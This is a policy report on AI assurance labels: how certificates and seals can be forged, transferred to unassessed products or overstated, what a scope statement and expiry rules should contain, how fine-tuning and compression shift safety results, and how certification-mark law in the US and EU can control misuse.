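# Protecting AI assurance labels from rebranding and implied endorsement

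## What AI assurance labels are and how they come to mislead

An AI assurance label is a certificate, seal, rating or quoted test result used to show buyers that an independent party has assessed an AI system or the organisation behind it. Companies put these labels on product pages and in tender documents and press releases. Labels have to be short because most buyers lack both the skill and the access to repeat the assessment. But a logo or one-line result is also easy to reuse, and it can end up attached to something nobody assessed.

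Labels are one part of AI assurance, which BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes as measuring whether an AI system is safe and does what its makers intended, and then telling others the result. Developers and the companies that deploy their systems can do this themselves, but labels get their value from outside assessors. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), these third-party firms made up a relatively small portion of the British assurance market in 2024, which had more than 524 companies and a gross value added of about £1.01 billion.

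### Evaluation, audit, certification and label

An evaluation tests the system itself by giving it tasks and measuring its outputs. The person or body that runs the test is the evaluator. For example, the British standards company BSI sells evaluations of language models that customers have adapted for their own use. The service, *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, consists of technical tests of the model's outputs against measurable criteria.

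An audit checks a system or an organisation against a set of rules. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) describes it as a check on compliance with regulations and ethical standards. Auditors may run tests, but much of their evidence comes from documents such as policies, training records and job descriptions.

The owner of a certification scheme sets the requirements for a label, and a certification body it has authorised decides whether an applicant meets them. The engineers' association IEEE divides the work this way in CertifAIEd, its AI ethics scheme. An assessor chooses the criteria that fit the product's risks and comments on the company's evidence before an authorised certifier takes over. IEEE also runs a registry for products that have been assessed but not certified. A company in that registry can truthfully call its product "assessed", but many buyers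 will think this means it is certified.

An accreditation body can oversee a certification body by checking that it is competent to certify against a particular standard. Accreditation for one standard does not cover others. For example, ANSI (2022) announced that its accreditation board had accredited the Alliance for Audited Media, a not-for-profit auditor of publishers, to certify news outlets against a journalism standard. That accreditation does not cover the AI certification that the Alliance now offers.

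The label is the part of the assurance work that reaches the buyer. In Britain, at least, the people who do that work do not yet share a professional standard. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a government-backed consortium has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, to prepare for certifying practitioners later.

### What current labels attest

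Two seals shown at the same size on a web page can mean quite different things. Typeform (2026), a maker of online forms, announced in June that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. This certification covers how a company organises its work on AI, not how any one model behaves. BSI lists performance testing as a separate service from this kind of certification.

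The Alliance for Audited Media's Ethical AI Certification also applies to an organisation. The *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide* describes the procedure. A publisher fills in a checklist under eight headings, from AI policy to staff training, and sends supporting documents. The Alliance reviews them, lists any gaps and gives the publisher time to close them. It names only the companies that pass, gives them a seal and a place on a public list, and reviews them every year. It checks samples of AI-generated content for the required disclosures, but not for errors. It also checks whether publishers that train or modify models have controls for bias. The seal therefore does not show that a newspaper's chatbot gives accurate answers, although a reader could take "Ethical AI" to mean that.

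The Alliance announced its first certified publisher in September 2026, under the title *Editor & Publisher Becomes First Publisher to Achieve AAM Ethical AI Certification*. The text below the headline is suitably narrow, stating that the review verified that the publisher's policies and procedures align with industry practice. The programme has come with membership since April (Alliance for Audited Media, 2026), so the publishers the Alliance certifies are also its members.

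AIQA Global announced a seal for products on 5 November 2026 in *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026). AIQA, a Chicago company that calls itself the first independent AI governance ratings firm, began by rating organisations. *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) describes its AIQ Score: 250 data points in five groups of 50, covering matters such as oversight, technical robustness and staff education, on a scale from 0 to 200 with a mean of 100. One of the founders told Shashoua that the score grades how ready a company is to adopt AI as the technology changes, not whether it has the latest technology. He also foresees AIQA using public disclosures to produce "shadow" ratings of every publicly traded company. The new seal extends the firm's work from companies to products. Its headline still refers to how the AI "is run", which is a promise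 about governance, but a hurried buyer who sees the seal on a product page could easily think it covers performance.

BSI's AI Performance Mark of Trust applies more directly to the AI system. In January 2026 the technology company iVolution earned it for a product called LAIM. BSI's *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026) describes a service that verifies that performance metrics, including robustness, bias and classification, are reported accurately. Strictly, this confirms that the published figures are correct, not that they show good performance. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported a further set of such products in October.

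Some AI assurance labels take little effort to get. For example, a business can fill in an online form called the *Certified AI Governance Assessment (CAGA)* and receive a platinum, gold or silver status with "an official certificate".

### One model under four names

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A developer builds a language model called Tern-2. An independent evaluator measures how often version 2.1 makes up facts when summarising English documents, and a scheme owner grants Tern-2 a label based on the result. A cloud company hosts the model in a service named Larkspur Text. A software vendor rents the model through that service, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on medical notes, adds standing instructions about tone and format, and names the product Notewright. A clinic then buys it as WardNote, the name the vendor uses in the health market.

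Everyone in this chain has some connection to a real assessment, but the clinic sees only the last name in the chain and whatever label the vendor puts beside it. At least five things can be wrong with that label.

A **forged label** is one that nobody granted. The vendor copies the layout of the certificate, types in "WardNote" and sends the file to the clinic. NSF's *Royal Aroma LLC* (2024) warned of a counterfeit certificate in circulation that listed the company as certified by Quality Assurance International (QAI), an organic certifier. The forger may also be a go-between. In NSF's *The Guard Agency/Right Coast Brands* (2023), the companies named had forged a QAI certificate and given it to one of their consulting clients, who may well have believed it was real.

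**A vendor can move a label to another product.** In this case the certificate is genuine, but it belongs to Tern-2 and the vendor shows it on the WardNote page. The evaluator never saw the medical fine-tuning or the added instructions, either of which can change how often the model makes things up. The vendor could truthfully make the component claim "WardNote contains Tern-2, which holds this label", but "WardNote is certified" is false. The same logo can appear beside either claim, so a clinic that looks only at the logo cannot tell which one the vendor is making. A seller can also move a label from a company to its product by printing the company's management-system certificate next to a chatbot.

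A label can mislead if the seal stays up after the developer replaces version 2.1 with 2.2, or after the scheme owner withdraws the label. NSF's *Extreme Health* (2018) reported that a company kept advertising products on Amazon as QAI certified after its certification had ended. The problem is worse for software because, unlike a packaged food, which stays the same once packed, a hosted model can change overnight without any sign visible to the clinic using it.

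A label can mislead when someone states a narrow result broadly. The evaluator counted invented facts in English summaries. If the vendor turns this into "independently verified as safe", the claim goes beyond what was tested, even for Tern-2 itself. Scheme owners also overstate results. The service behind the BSI mark verifies that a company reports certain metrics accurately, yet BSI says in the same announcement that the result lets readers trust the "safety and security" of iVolution's products. BSI also describes the mark as verifying that systems "are not influenced by AI bias", which is a much broader claim than that a bias figure is accurate. No one forged or moved anything in that case, but the claim was broader in the sales copy than in the technical description.

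**A test presented as approval.** A vendor writes that its product is "approved by" an evaluator that only ran a test and published a number. The evaluator may think the number is poor, or may have no view on whether clinics should buy the product. This is implied endorsement, and it misstates the evaluator's opinion even when every fact about the product is correct. Accreditation bodies print warnings about this problem. For example, a certificate from IAS (2025) for a certification body in Shenzhen carries the line "Accreditation does not imply endorsement of the products".

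One misleading page can combine several of these, but each needs a different remedy. A list of valid certificates helps readers spot a forgery but does little about exaggerated descriptions of a real certificate, and careful wording on a certificate doesn't stop someone from forging one. The five also don't cover whether the original assessment was any good. US government investigators exposed that weakness when they obtained Energy Star labels for products that did not exist.

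### Do people respond to AI labels?

If buyers ignored labels, misuse would matter less. The experiments disagree on this.

Scharowski et al. interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in a sample representative of the Swiss census. Certification labels raised trust in AI systems and willingness to use them in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, ran a preregistered online experiment and found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal, whose trust in the system rose. Participants wanted seals for formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system has some property) more than any other kind, but understood them least.

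Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser with no further information, another had one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, and another had one with a formal proof that it respected the client's preferences. A control group had a certified human adviser. The kind of assurance had almost no effect on trust or on the sum people invested. Learning afterwards whether the investment had succeeded or failed had a substantial effect. The group with the proof had a higher median investment, but the figures in the abstract are inconsistent (medians of €65,000 and €50,000 from a stake of €10,000), so this is weak evidence that the proof increased investment.

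One attempt to reconcile such results is the "trust tipping point", which Wischnewski and colleagues took from earlier work by Adam and colleagues. The idea is that a label can only add trust where trust is missing. Tausch and colleagues describe the tipping point as a ceiling, meaning that a label helps below some level of trustworthiness and adds nothing above it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes a hump, with labels working best for moderately trustworthy systems and having less effect at both extremes. The two versions agree about products that people already trust but differ on dubious ones. If there is a ceiling, the least trustworthy vendor gains most from a borrowed seal. With a hump, buyers discount a seal on a product that already looks bad, so the vendor who gains most is one who looks passable, as WardNote's probably does.

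Either version could explain the conflict if the Swiss respondents began with less trust, or more middling trust, than Wischnewski's participants. The two studies used different people and different scenarios, so comparing them cannot settle the question. Wischnewski and colleagues also used the theory to interpret a null result they already had, which is weaker evidence for the theory than predicting the result would have been.

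The issuer's reputation is a simpler explanation, and the exception that Wischnewski and colleagues found directly supports it. Fischer and colleagues showed 16 practitioners prototype labels for model performance and energy use, and also found that usability and the credibility of the labelling authority influenced trust most. One practitioner called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". If this explanation is right, a seal from an unknown body does little to build trust, and someone who wants to mislead gains more by misusing a well-known evaluator's name.

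A label can also change people's opinion of an AI system without much changing their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings rather than assurance labels. Participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings slightly lowered moral trust in the chatbot (by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations) and had limited effect on how far people followed its advice.

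In a further experiment, Wischnewski and three co-authors studied what happens after people start using a labelled system. Her research centre, RC Trust, lists the study as *Certified But Imperfect* (April 2026). According to a summary on the website OwnYourAI, an unreliable system disappointed people more when it was certified, and their trust fell more sharply, because the certificate had raised their expectations.

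## Stating what was assessed and when the result expires

The clinic in the invented example sees a seal beside the name WardNote. To find out whether the seal applies to the product it is buying, the clinic needs a scope statement, which gives the version the evaluator assessed, the tests and conditions, and the date or event at which the result expires.

### What the statement has to contain

The statement of what was assessed should begin with the exact version of the model, because the developer can keep the product name "Tern-2" while replacing the model behind it. The evaluator should also check that the service supplied the requested version. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) discarded 2,000 responses from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

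The software and instructions around the model need a field too. In a finished product, the model works under the vendor's standing instructions and may have a search tool, a memory of earlier conversations, or a router that sends some questions to another model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, uses the term "configuration drift" for audit results that go out of date because these parts have changed. Enabling one new tool can change the risk of harmful failures even if the model stays the same. Safeguards such as input and output filters should have a separate line, since someone can loosen them or switch them off without changing anything else.

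Besides naming the benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), the statement should give the number and language of the test items, the question format, who or what scored the answers, and the pass mark. Gringras found that removing the multiple-choice options from a bias benchmark could raise a model's score from 90% to 99% on the same questions. Across the benchmarks, changing the format moved measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. The scoring method also matters, because four of five exploratory findings would have been different if Gringras had used a keyword rule to detect refusals.

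The remaining fields are how much access the evaluator had, when it ran the tests, what it left out, and which events cause the result to expire. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give a reason for every exclusion, because readers should view a test skipped for lack of time differently from one skipped because the company refused access.

Certificates for a company's management system already routinely include some of this information. The international standard for the bodies that issue them is ISO/IEC 17021-1, which Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017) reproduces unchanged. It requires each certificate to have an identification code, effective and expiry dates, the edition of the management system standard that the auditors used, and some way to tell a revised certificate from an obsolete one. An AI label needs all of these plus the technical fields.

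### A bad statement and a good one

A bad statement for the invented model could be a single line:

> Tern-2: independently tested for factual accuracy, 2026.

Nothing in it is false. But it would fit any version of Tern-2, in any language, on any subject, with any result, and a vendor could paste it beside WardNote without changing a word. A better one, with an invented evaluator and invented figures, might read:

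> Ostrey Labs tested Tern-2 version 2.1, uncompressed, from 3 to 14 August 2026. It used the developer's own service with the default instructions and safety filter on and no search tool. The model summarised 1,000 English news and business documents. Two people checked each summary against its source and found at least one invented fact in 28 summaries (2.8%; 95% confidence interval 1.9% to 4.0%). The label allows up to 5%. Ostrey Labs had no access to the model's internals or training records and did not test medical text, other languages, or the handling of harmful requests. The result does not cover fine-tuned or compressed copies, or products that add their own instructions. The result expires on 28 February 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, the default instructions or the filter.

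The clinic can now see that the label does not cover WardNote, a fine-tuned copy with added instructions that works on medical text. But few buyers will read 140 words on a product page, so the page could show the version, the figure and the end date, and link to the rest.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A vendor can still conclude too much from a complete scope statement. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), offers a three-step check. The reader first decides whether the claim is about a criterion, which a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or a construct, which is abstract, such as intelligence. The reader then writes the claim out in full, and finally asks whether the evidence supports that exact claim.

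For this last step the brief lists five kinds of validity, each with its own question:

- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do its results agree with a standard that researchers have already validated?
- Construct validity: does it measure the thing it is supposed to measure, and not, say, skill at taking tests?
- External validity: do the results hold in other settings?
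- Consequential validity: does the evaluation take account of what happens when people interpret and use the scores?

The brief's worked example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. If a model scores well, the narrowest claim is that it can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Salaudeen and colleagues find that GPQA largely supports this claim. A wider claim, that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences, needs more evidence because GPQA covers only three sciences and its multiple-choice format may miss deeper analysis. The researchers would want the test to include medicine, engineering and open-ended questions. The widest claim, that the model is capable of general graduate-level reasoning, is largely unsupported. To support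 it, a developer would have to show that the test covers different kinds of reasoning, that its results agree with those of other reasoning tests, and that the ability carries over to problems outside science.

The same exercise works on Tern-2. The 2.8% figure supports "version 2.1 seldom invents facts when it summarises English news and business documents". It doesn't support "Tern-2 writes accurate summaries", since a summary can omit a document's main point without inventing anything. The framework has no pass mark, and its creators describe their own grading of GPQA as subjective, so two scheme owners could disagree about borderline claims. It is more useful for rejecting the broadest claims, which marketing departments prefer.

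### Certifying a company or certifying a product

Some labels cannot support any claim about a product. The main example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard in Typeform's announcement. Auditors may not even examine the whole company, because the "organisation" on the certificate can be a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

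Clause 8.3.1 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars companies from putting a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or using it in any other way that people might take to mean that the product conforms. Clause 8.3.3 allows a written statement on packaging or in accompanying information if it names the company, the type of management system and standard, and the certification body, and does not imply that the product is certified. *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017), from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, addresses whether this applies to a tomato can or a milk bottle. The mark cannot go on the bottle, but the statement can, as long as it refers to the management system.

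Software has no physical packaging. The chat window or login screen is probably the nearest equivalent to the product itself, and a product page resembles accompanying information. If so, a vendor could write "Our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 by [named body]" on the product page for Notewright. Placing the logo next to the product name would break the last part of clause 8.3.1, which is the part most relevant to AI because the rest of the clause is about physical goods.

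The newer ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A buyer who asks for the certificate instead of accepting the logo should therefore find this disclaimer. The introduction also gives the proper route for a company that wants a mark on its AI product, which is a separate product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065. That scheme can reuse the management-system certificate as part of its evidence.

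The two kinds of certificate should also expire differently. A management-system certificate normally runs for three years, with an audit at least once a year. The company must promptly report anything that could affect the management system, such as a change of owner, key staff or sites, or a major change to its processes. These examples don't include a new model version, which makes sense for a certificate about procedures, but a developer could replace its model a dozen times in those three years. AIQI Consortium says no widely adopted standard yet fully deals with changes in performance after retraining.

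### How deeply the evaluator looked

Buyers need some idea of how thorough an evaluation was, whether it tested a product or audited a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most capable AI. At the lowest level, the auditor examines one system and mostly relies on what the company says, while at the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat.

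| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What may still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions from outside, with safety filters on and off; some non-public information about the system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the internals of key systems; safety documents; sample logs; staff across several teams | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
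| 3, high | Several years | All models in full; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

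The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They called level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 includes checking that the model on sale is the one the auditor examined.

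An assurance level helps a buyer interpret a favorable finding. At level 1, "We found no evidence of dangerous abilities" means that the auditor found none in a few weeks of testing from outside the company. At level 2, the auditor might also have rerun the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The invented test of Tern-2 would not reach even level 1, because Ostrey Labs tested only one version in one configuration and saw no internal information.

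An assurance level can mislead buyers when it appears alone as a badge. It measures confidence in the auditor's finding, and Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer who sees "Level 3" on one product and "Level 1" on another will naturally assume the first is better. The number also leaves out which risks the auditor covered and when. A scheme owner that adopts the levels should therefore never let anyone print the number without the conclusion beside it.

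Combined safety scores have a similar weakness. Gringras tested six leading models on four benchmarks and estimated the reliability of one composite score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval, 0 to 0.879, is too wide for deciding whether to release a model. Averaging refusal rates also gives a high score to a model that refuses everything. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) use such an average over seven benchmarks in *SafeTune* to measure how far models drift after fine-tuning, but warn against treating a higher figure alone as certification.

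### What modification does to test results

How strict the expiry rules should be depends on how much results change when someone modifies the system. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instruction data, and both models then gave more harmful answers on average.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested the same idea with newer models and many more runs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general-purpose datasets stripped of safety questions, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset (the seed sets the chance elements of training). They then gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every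 combination. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 0.73 of the unsafe requests with one seed and 0.82 with another, with identical data and settings. A vendor therefore can't rely on someone else's test of a model trained the same way. Harmfulness rose far less when the researchers trained the Llama model on its own answers, so most of the increase seems to come from new content.

Medical fine-tuning, which the vendor of WardNote carried out, gives less predictable results. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the measure of unsafe responses was 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.8 for one medical version of it, but 61.2, the worst case, for another called UltraMedical. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, found that safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 and from 6.40 to 4.85 between two Qwen3 models and their medical versions.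 Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved consistently in UltraMedical models and declined in three other medical families. The tests behind the two UltraMedical results differed, and the exact models may have too, but a scheme owner could not have guessed either result from the words "fine-tuned on medical data".

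Different tests can give conflicting results for the same model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics that was much less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another. Results can also depend on the language of the test. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), versions of Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT fine-tuned in other languages generally looked safer than the original in English tests. But the version fine-tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many adversarial prompts in Portuguese, which retesting only in English would not have shown.

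Compression is easier to overlook, since the vendor adds no data and may keep the version number. The usual method, quantisation, stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and compression format, across six models of up to about seven billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, so a company that checked only text quality would have approved all nine. Seven of the nine used one of two popular four-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ. With the three mildest formats, refusals changed by less than 3 points.

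The software around the model can matter as much. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tests compressors, which shorten the input before the model reads it. With one compressor, refusals of harmful prompts by LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 96.15% to 36.54%, and with another, refusals by LLaMA-2-7B-Chat fell from 97.44% to 85.9%.

Gringras compared asking models questions directly with three common ways of building a model into a larger program. Letting the model reason in steps with simple tools, or adding a second copy as a critic, changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. Splitting each task into parts for separate copies lowered it by 7.3 points, but much of this drop may come from the question format, since splitting removed the answer options from most parts. The average also doesn't show how much the effect differed between models. On a test of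 flattery, splitting lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Each program had its own internal instructions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of changing instructions, and the evidence on that effect is thinner than the evidence on fine-tuning.

Almost all of these experiments measured refusals, bias or flattery, and most used small models. None counted invented facts in summaries, the subject of Tern-2's label. Kadadekar's results suggest that a change can ruin one property and leave another intact, so a retest should use the label's own tests.

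### Which changes should end a label

Brundage and colleagues argue that a finding should lapse automatically once its assumptions fail. AI systems change so often that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the system reaches its users, and define which changes count as material. After a material change, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed it. Under a similar rule in aviation, an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

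They concede that nobody has yet agreed how large a change in an AI system must be to count, and they warn auditors against overreacting. A level 1 audit also costs $300,000 or more, so a developer that updates its model every month could not pay for a new one each time. A scheme owner can ease this by treating changes in two ways. Some changes end the label at once, and it returns only after a new assessment. Others leave the label in place while the evaluator reruns the label's tests by a deadline.

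On the evidence so far, any change to what the model has learned should end the label, whether the developer releases a new version or someone fine-tunes the old one on harmless data. The measured effects of such changes are too large and erratic for the label to remain valid until the model is reassessed. Compressing the model to four bits or fewer, adding software that splits or shortens the input, or loosening any safeguard in the scope statement should also end the label. If the cloud company in the example compresses Tern-2 to four bits to save on hosting, the label stops covering Larkspur Text, even though the version number is still 2.1.

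A retest should be enough after milder compression, the addition of a reasoning step or critic, or edits to the standing instructions, though for instructions this is more a judgement than a finding. New tools that can search the internet or act on other systems are harder to classify, because Gringras gave the models only a calculator, a text search within the prompt and a scratchpad. Until someone measures the effect of such tools, the cautious choice is to end the label when one is added. The four-bit threshold for compression is also provisional, because it comes from one study of small models.

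These rules work only for changes that somebody reports or detects. The fixed end date covers the rest. A hosted model can change without the buyer noticing, so its end date should probably be months away rather than years.

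## Gaining legal control over the label

The scope statement shows the clinic that the label covers only Tern-2 version 2.1, but it can't make the vendor of WardNote take the logo down. The scheme owner needs a legal right to do that, above all against companies it has never dealt with. The developer of Tern-2 signed an agreement to get the label, but the cloud company and the vendor did not sign one.

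### Contract, trade mark, certification mark or statute

A contract alone is the cheapest option. The developer promises to use the label only for version 2.1, and the scheme owner can sue if the developer breaks that promise. But a contract generally binds only the parties to it. If the vendor copies the logo from the developer's website, the scheme owner has no agreement to enforce and must rely on general law, such as consumer-law bans on false claims of approval.

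An ordinary trade mark also works against third parties, but it can be a poor fit for a quality label. ÖKO-Test Verlag, a German firm that tests consumer products, ran into this problem in a dispute over toothpaste. According to Mondaq's *ECJ On Trade Mark Protection Of Quality Labels*, the firm had registered its label as a trade mark for printed matter, testing and consumer advice. Manufacturers with good ratings could pay to print the label on their products until the next test. The toothpaste maker Dr. Liebe took a licence in 2005 and was still using the label in 2014, on a different toothpaste from the one tested.

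The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in *ÖKO-Test Verlag v Dr. Rudolf Liebe* (2019) that the owner of such a mark cannot use the basic infringement rules to keep it off products unlike those it is registered for. A well-known label has wider protection, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2020). This wider protection also mattered in three German lawsuits against dealers who had advertised with a slightly altered ÖKO-TEST label without ever signing a licence.

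Registering the label for the products themselves creates a different problem. In *WF Gözze Frottierweberei v Verein Bremer Baumwollbörse* (2017), the CJEU held that putting an ordinary mark on goods purely as a label of quality is not "genuine use". Under the European Union (2017) trade mark regulation, an owner that makes no genuine use of a mark for five years can lose it. A new AI scheme owner could therefore lose an ordinary mark registered for software, but if it registers the mark for testing services instead, it may be unable to keep the mark off untested software until the label is famous. A court might find AI testing and AI software more alike than testing and toothpaste, but relying on that would be risky.

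A certification mark avoids this problem because its purpose is to appear on other companies' certified products. It too binds people who never signed an agreement.

A legislature can also reserve a name by statute, as US federal law does with "organic" on food. This binds everyone, but a private scheme owner cannot impose it alone. Energy Star, the US energy-efficiency label, combines several of these tools. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which runs it, Congress ordered the government to preserve the label's integrity, the label is a registered certification mark, and brand owners and retailers sign partnership agreements to use it.

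| Legal basis | What the scheme owner can stop | Does it bind a reseller that never signed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract alone | Breaches of the agreement | No | Strangers can copy the label |
| Ordinary trade mark with licences | Confusing use on the registered goods or services and similar ones; more if the label is well known | Yes | Poor fit for quality labels in the EU |
| Certification mark with licences | Use on uncertified products, and misleading use even by certified companies | Yes | The owner must stay neutral and control its use |
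| Name protected by statute | Whatever the statute forbids | Yes | Needs a legislature |

For most private AI labels, a certification mark with a licence is the best choice.

### The US certification mark and how an owner loses it

Under 15 U.S.C. § 1127, a certification mark is a word, name, symbol or device that certifies something about the goods or services of someone other than the mark's owner. That person must already use the mark, or the owner must genuinely intend to let them use it. The mark can certify origin, material, method of manufacture, quality, accuracy or other characteristics, or that members of a union did the work. An AI system's measured rate of invented facts should fit under "accuracy" or "quality".

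Only the organisation that awards the certification can register the mark. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Certification mark applications*, an inspector that merely works for the certifier does not own it. If Ostrey Labs tests models on a scheme owner's behalf, the scheme owner must apply. It has to swear that it legitimately controls the mark's use and does not make or market the goods or services that carry it. It also files its standards and a certification statement listing every characteristic that the mark certifies. Schweichler and Marie (2025), in *Registering a Certification Mark in the United States*, add that the application must describe the goods or services clearly, in the language of the industry. For example, "Hosted language models that invented facts in no more than 5% of English summaries in the certifier's test" would be much better than "Trustworthy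 AI".

After registration, anyone who believes the mark harms them can petition to cancel it. The U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration*, section 1064, gives four grounds that apply only to certification marks. These grounds never expire, unlike some objections to a trade mark, which expire after five years. The Federal Trade Commission can also apply to cancel the mark on these grounds, without paying a fee.

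An owner can lose the mark if it does not control how people use it, or cannot legitimately do so. An AI evaluator risks this if it offers its seal as a free download and never checks who took it, or if it labels a hosted model and cannot tell when the developer replaces it. The law firm Finnegan describes licence agreements as the means of control, since the owner can refuse a licence to anyone below the standard and withdraw it from anyone who later falls below. Section 1064 doesn't specify how much misuse is enough for an owner to lose the mark.

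**Trading in the certified goods.** The owner may not produce or market anything that carries its mark, although it may advertise the scheme and the products that pass. Finnegan explains that a company can't credibly both set a standard and sell products under it. An evaluator that sells a content filter therefore may not put its own certification mark on that filter. The rule's wording does not clearly stop the evaluator from selling an unlabelled filter while certifying competitors' filters. That would still look bad to the competitors, and the EU does not allow it.

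**Use for other purposes.** An evaluator may use its certification mark only to certify. If it prints the seal on conference sponsorships, or lets a developer display it as a "research partner", it gives people a reason to challenge the mark. The USPTO also refuses to register one mark as both a certification mark and an ordinary trade mark for the same goods or services. Ostrey Labs should therefore keep its company name and logo for its own testing business and design a visibly different seal. Membership badges also need their own design, because the USPTO treats a sign of membership in an organisation as a collective mark. Companies can use a certification mark without joining an organisation.

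**Discriminatory refusal.** The owner of a certification mark may not discriminate by refusing to certify, or to continue certifying, someone who meets the standard. *Missing the (Certification) Mark* (Rubin, 2019) describes how Alaska's agriculture division, which owns the "Alaska Grown" mark, would not certify cannabis grown, harvested and sold in the state because it feared losing federal funding. An AI scheme owner could face similar pressure if one developer provided most of its funding and a competitor of that developer applied. The owner might also have legitimate reasons to refuse a product, such as its use in mass surveillance. Writing that exclusion into the published standard beforehand would be safer than inventing it after someone applies.

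### Certification marks in the EU and the UK

The EU applies a stricter neutrality rule. Article 83 of its regulation bars the owner from running a business that supplies goods or services "of the kind certified". An evaluator that sells a chatbot and certifies other companies' chatbots could not hold an EU mark, though it might keep a US one if its own chatbot never carried it. Article 89 also prevents the owner from transferring the mark to anyone who fails this test, so a chatbot developer could not buy a respected chatbot label.

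Article 84 requires the applicant to file "regulations of use" within two months of applying. These state who may use the mark, which characteristics it certifies, how the certifier tests them and supervises use, and what sanctions apply. *Regulations of Use (RoU)*, from the EU's trade mark office (EUIPO), asks for the frequency of tests, the testers' qualifications, and the events that trigger extra tests. For an AI label, those events should include the changes that end the label or require a retest. Random checks are enough, and the mark's owner can have outside specialists do the testing.

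Amended regulations take effect only once EUIPO enters the change in its register. This is awkward for AI labels because AI tests go out of date quickly. EUIPO lets applicants describe the certified characteristics in general terms and put the technical detail in annexes or on linked web pages. But the list of authorised users is the only linked page that EUIPO expressly says the owner can update without amending the regulations.

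When a mark certifies services, EUIPO also wants its regulations to describe the service rather than the features of the company providing it. The USPTO, by contrast, accepts marks that certify providers, such as the one for registered paralegals in Florida. A label for a company's AI governance may therefore be easier to register in the US than in the EU. Article 85 also requires EUIPO to refuse a mark that is likely to mislead the public about its significance. EUIPO could refuse a "Safe AI" label on that ground if the label only covers whether a system invents facts.

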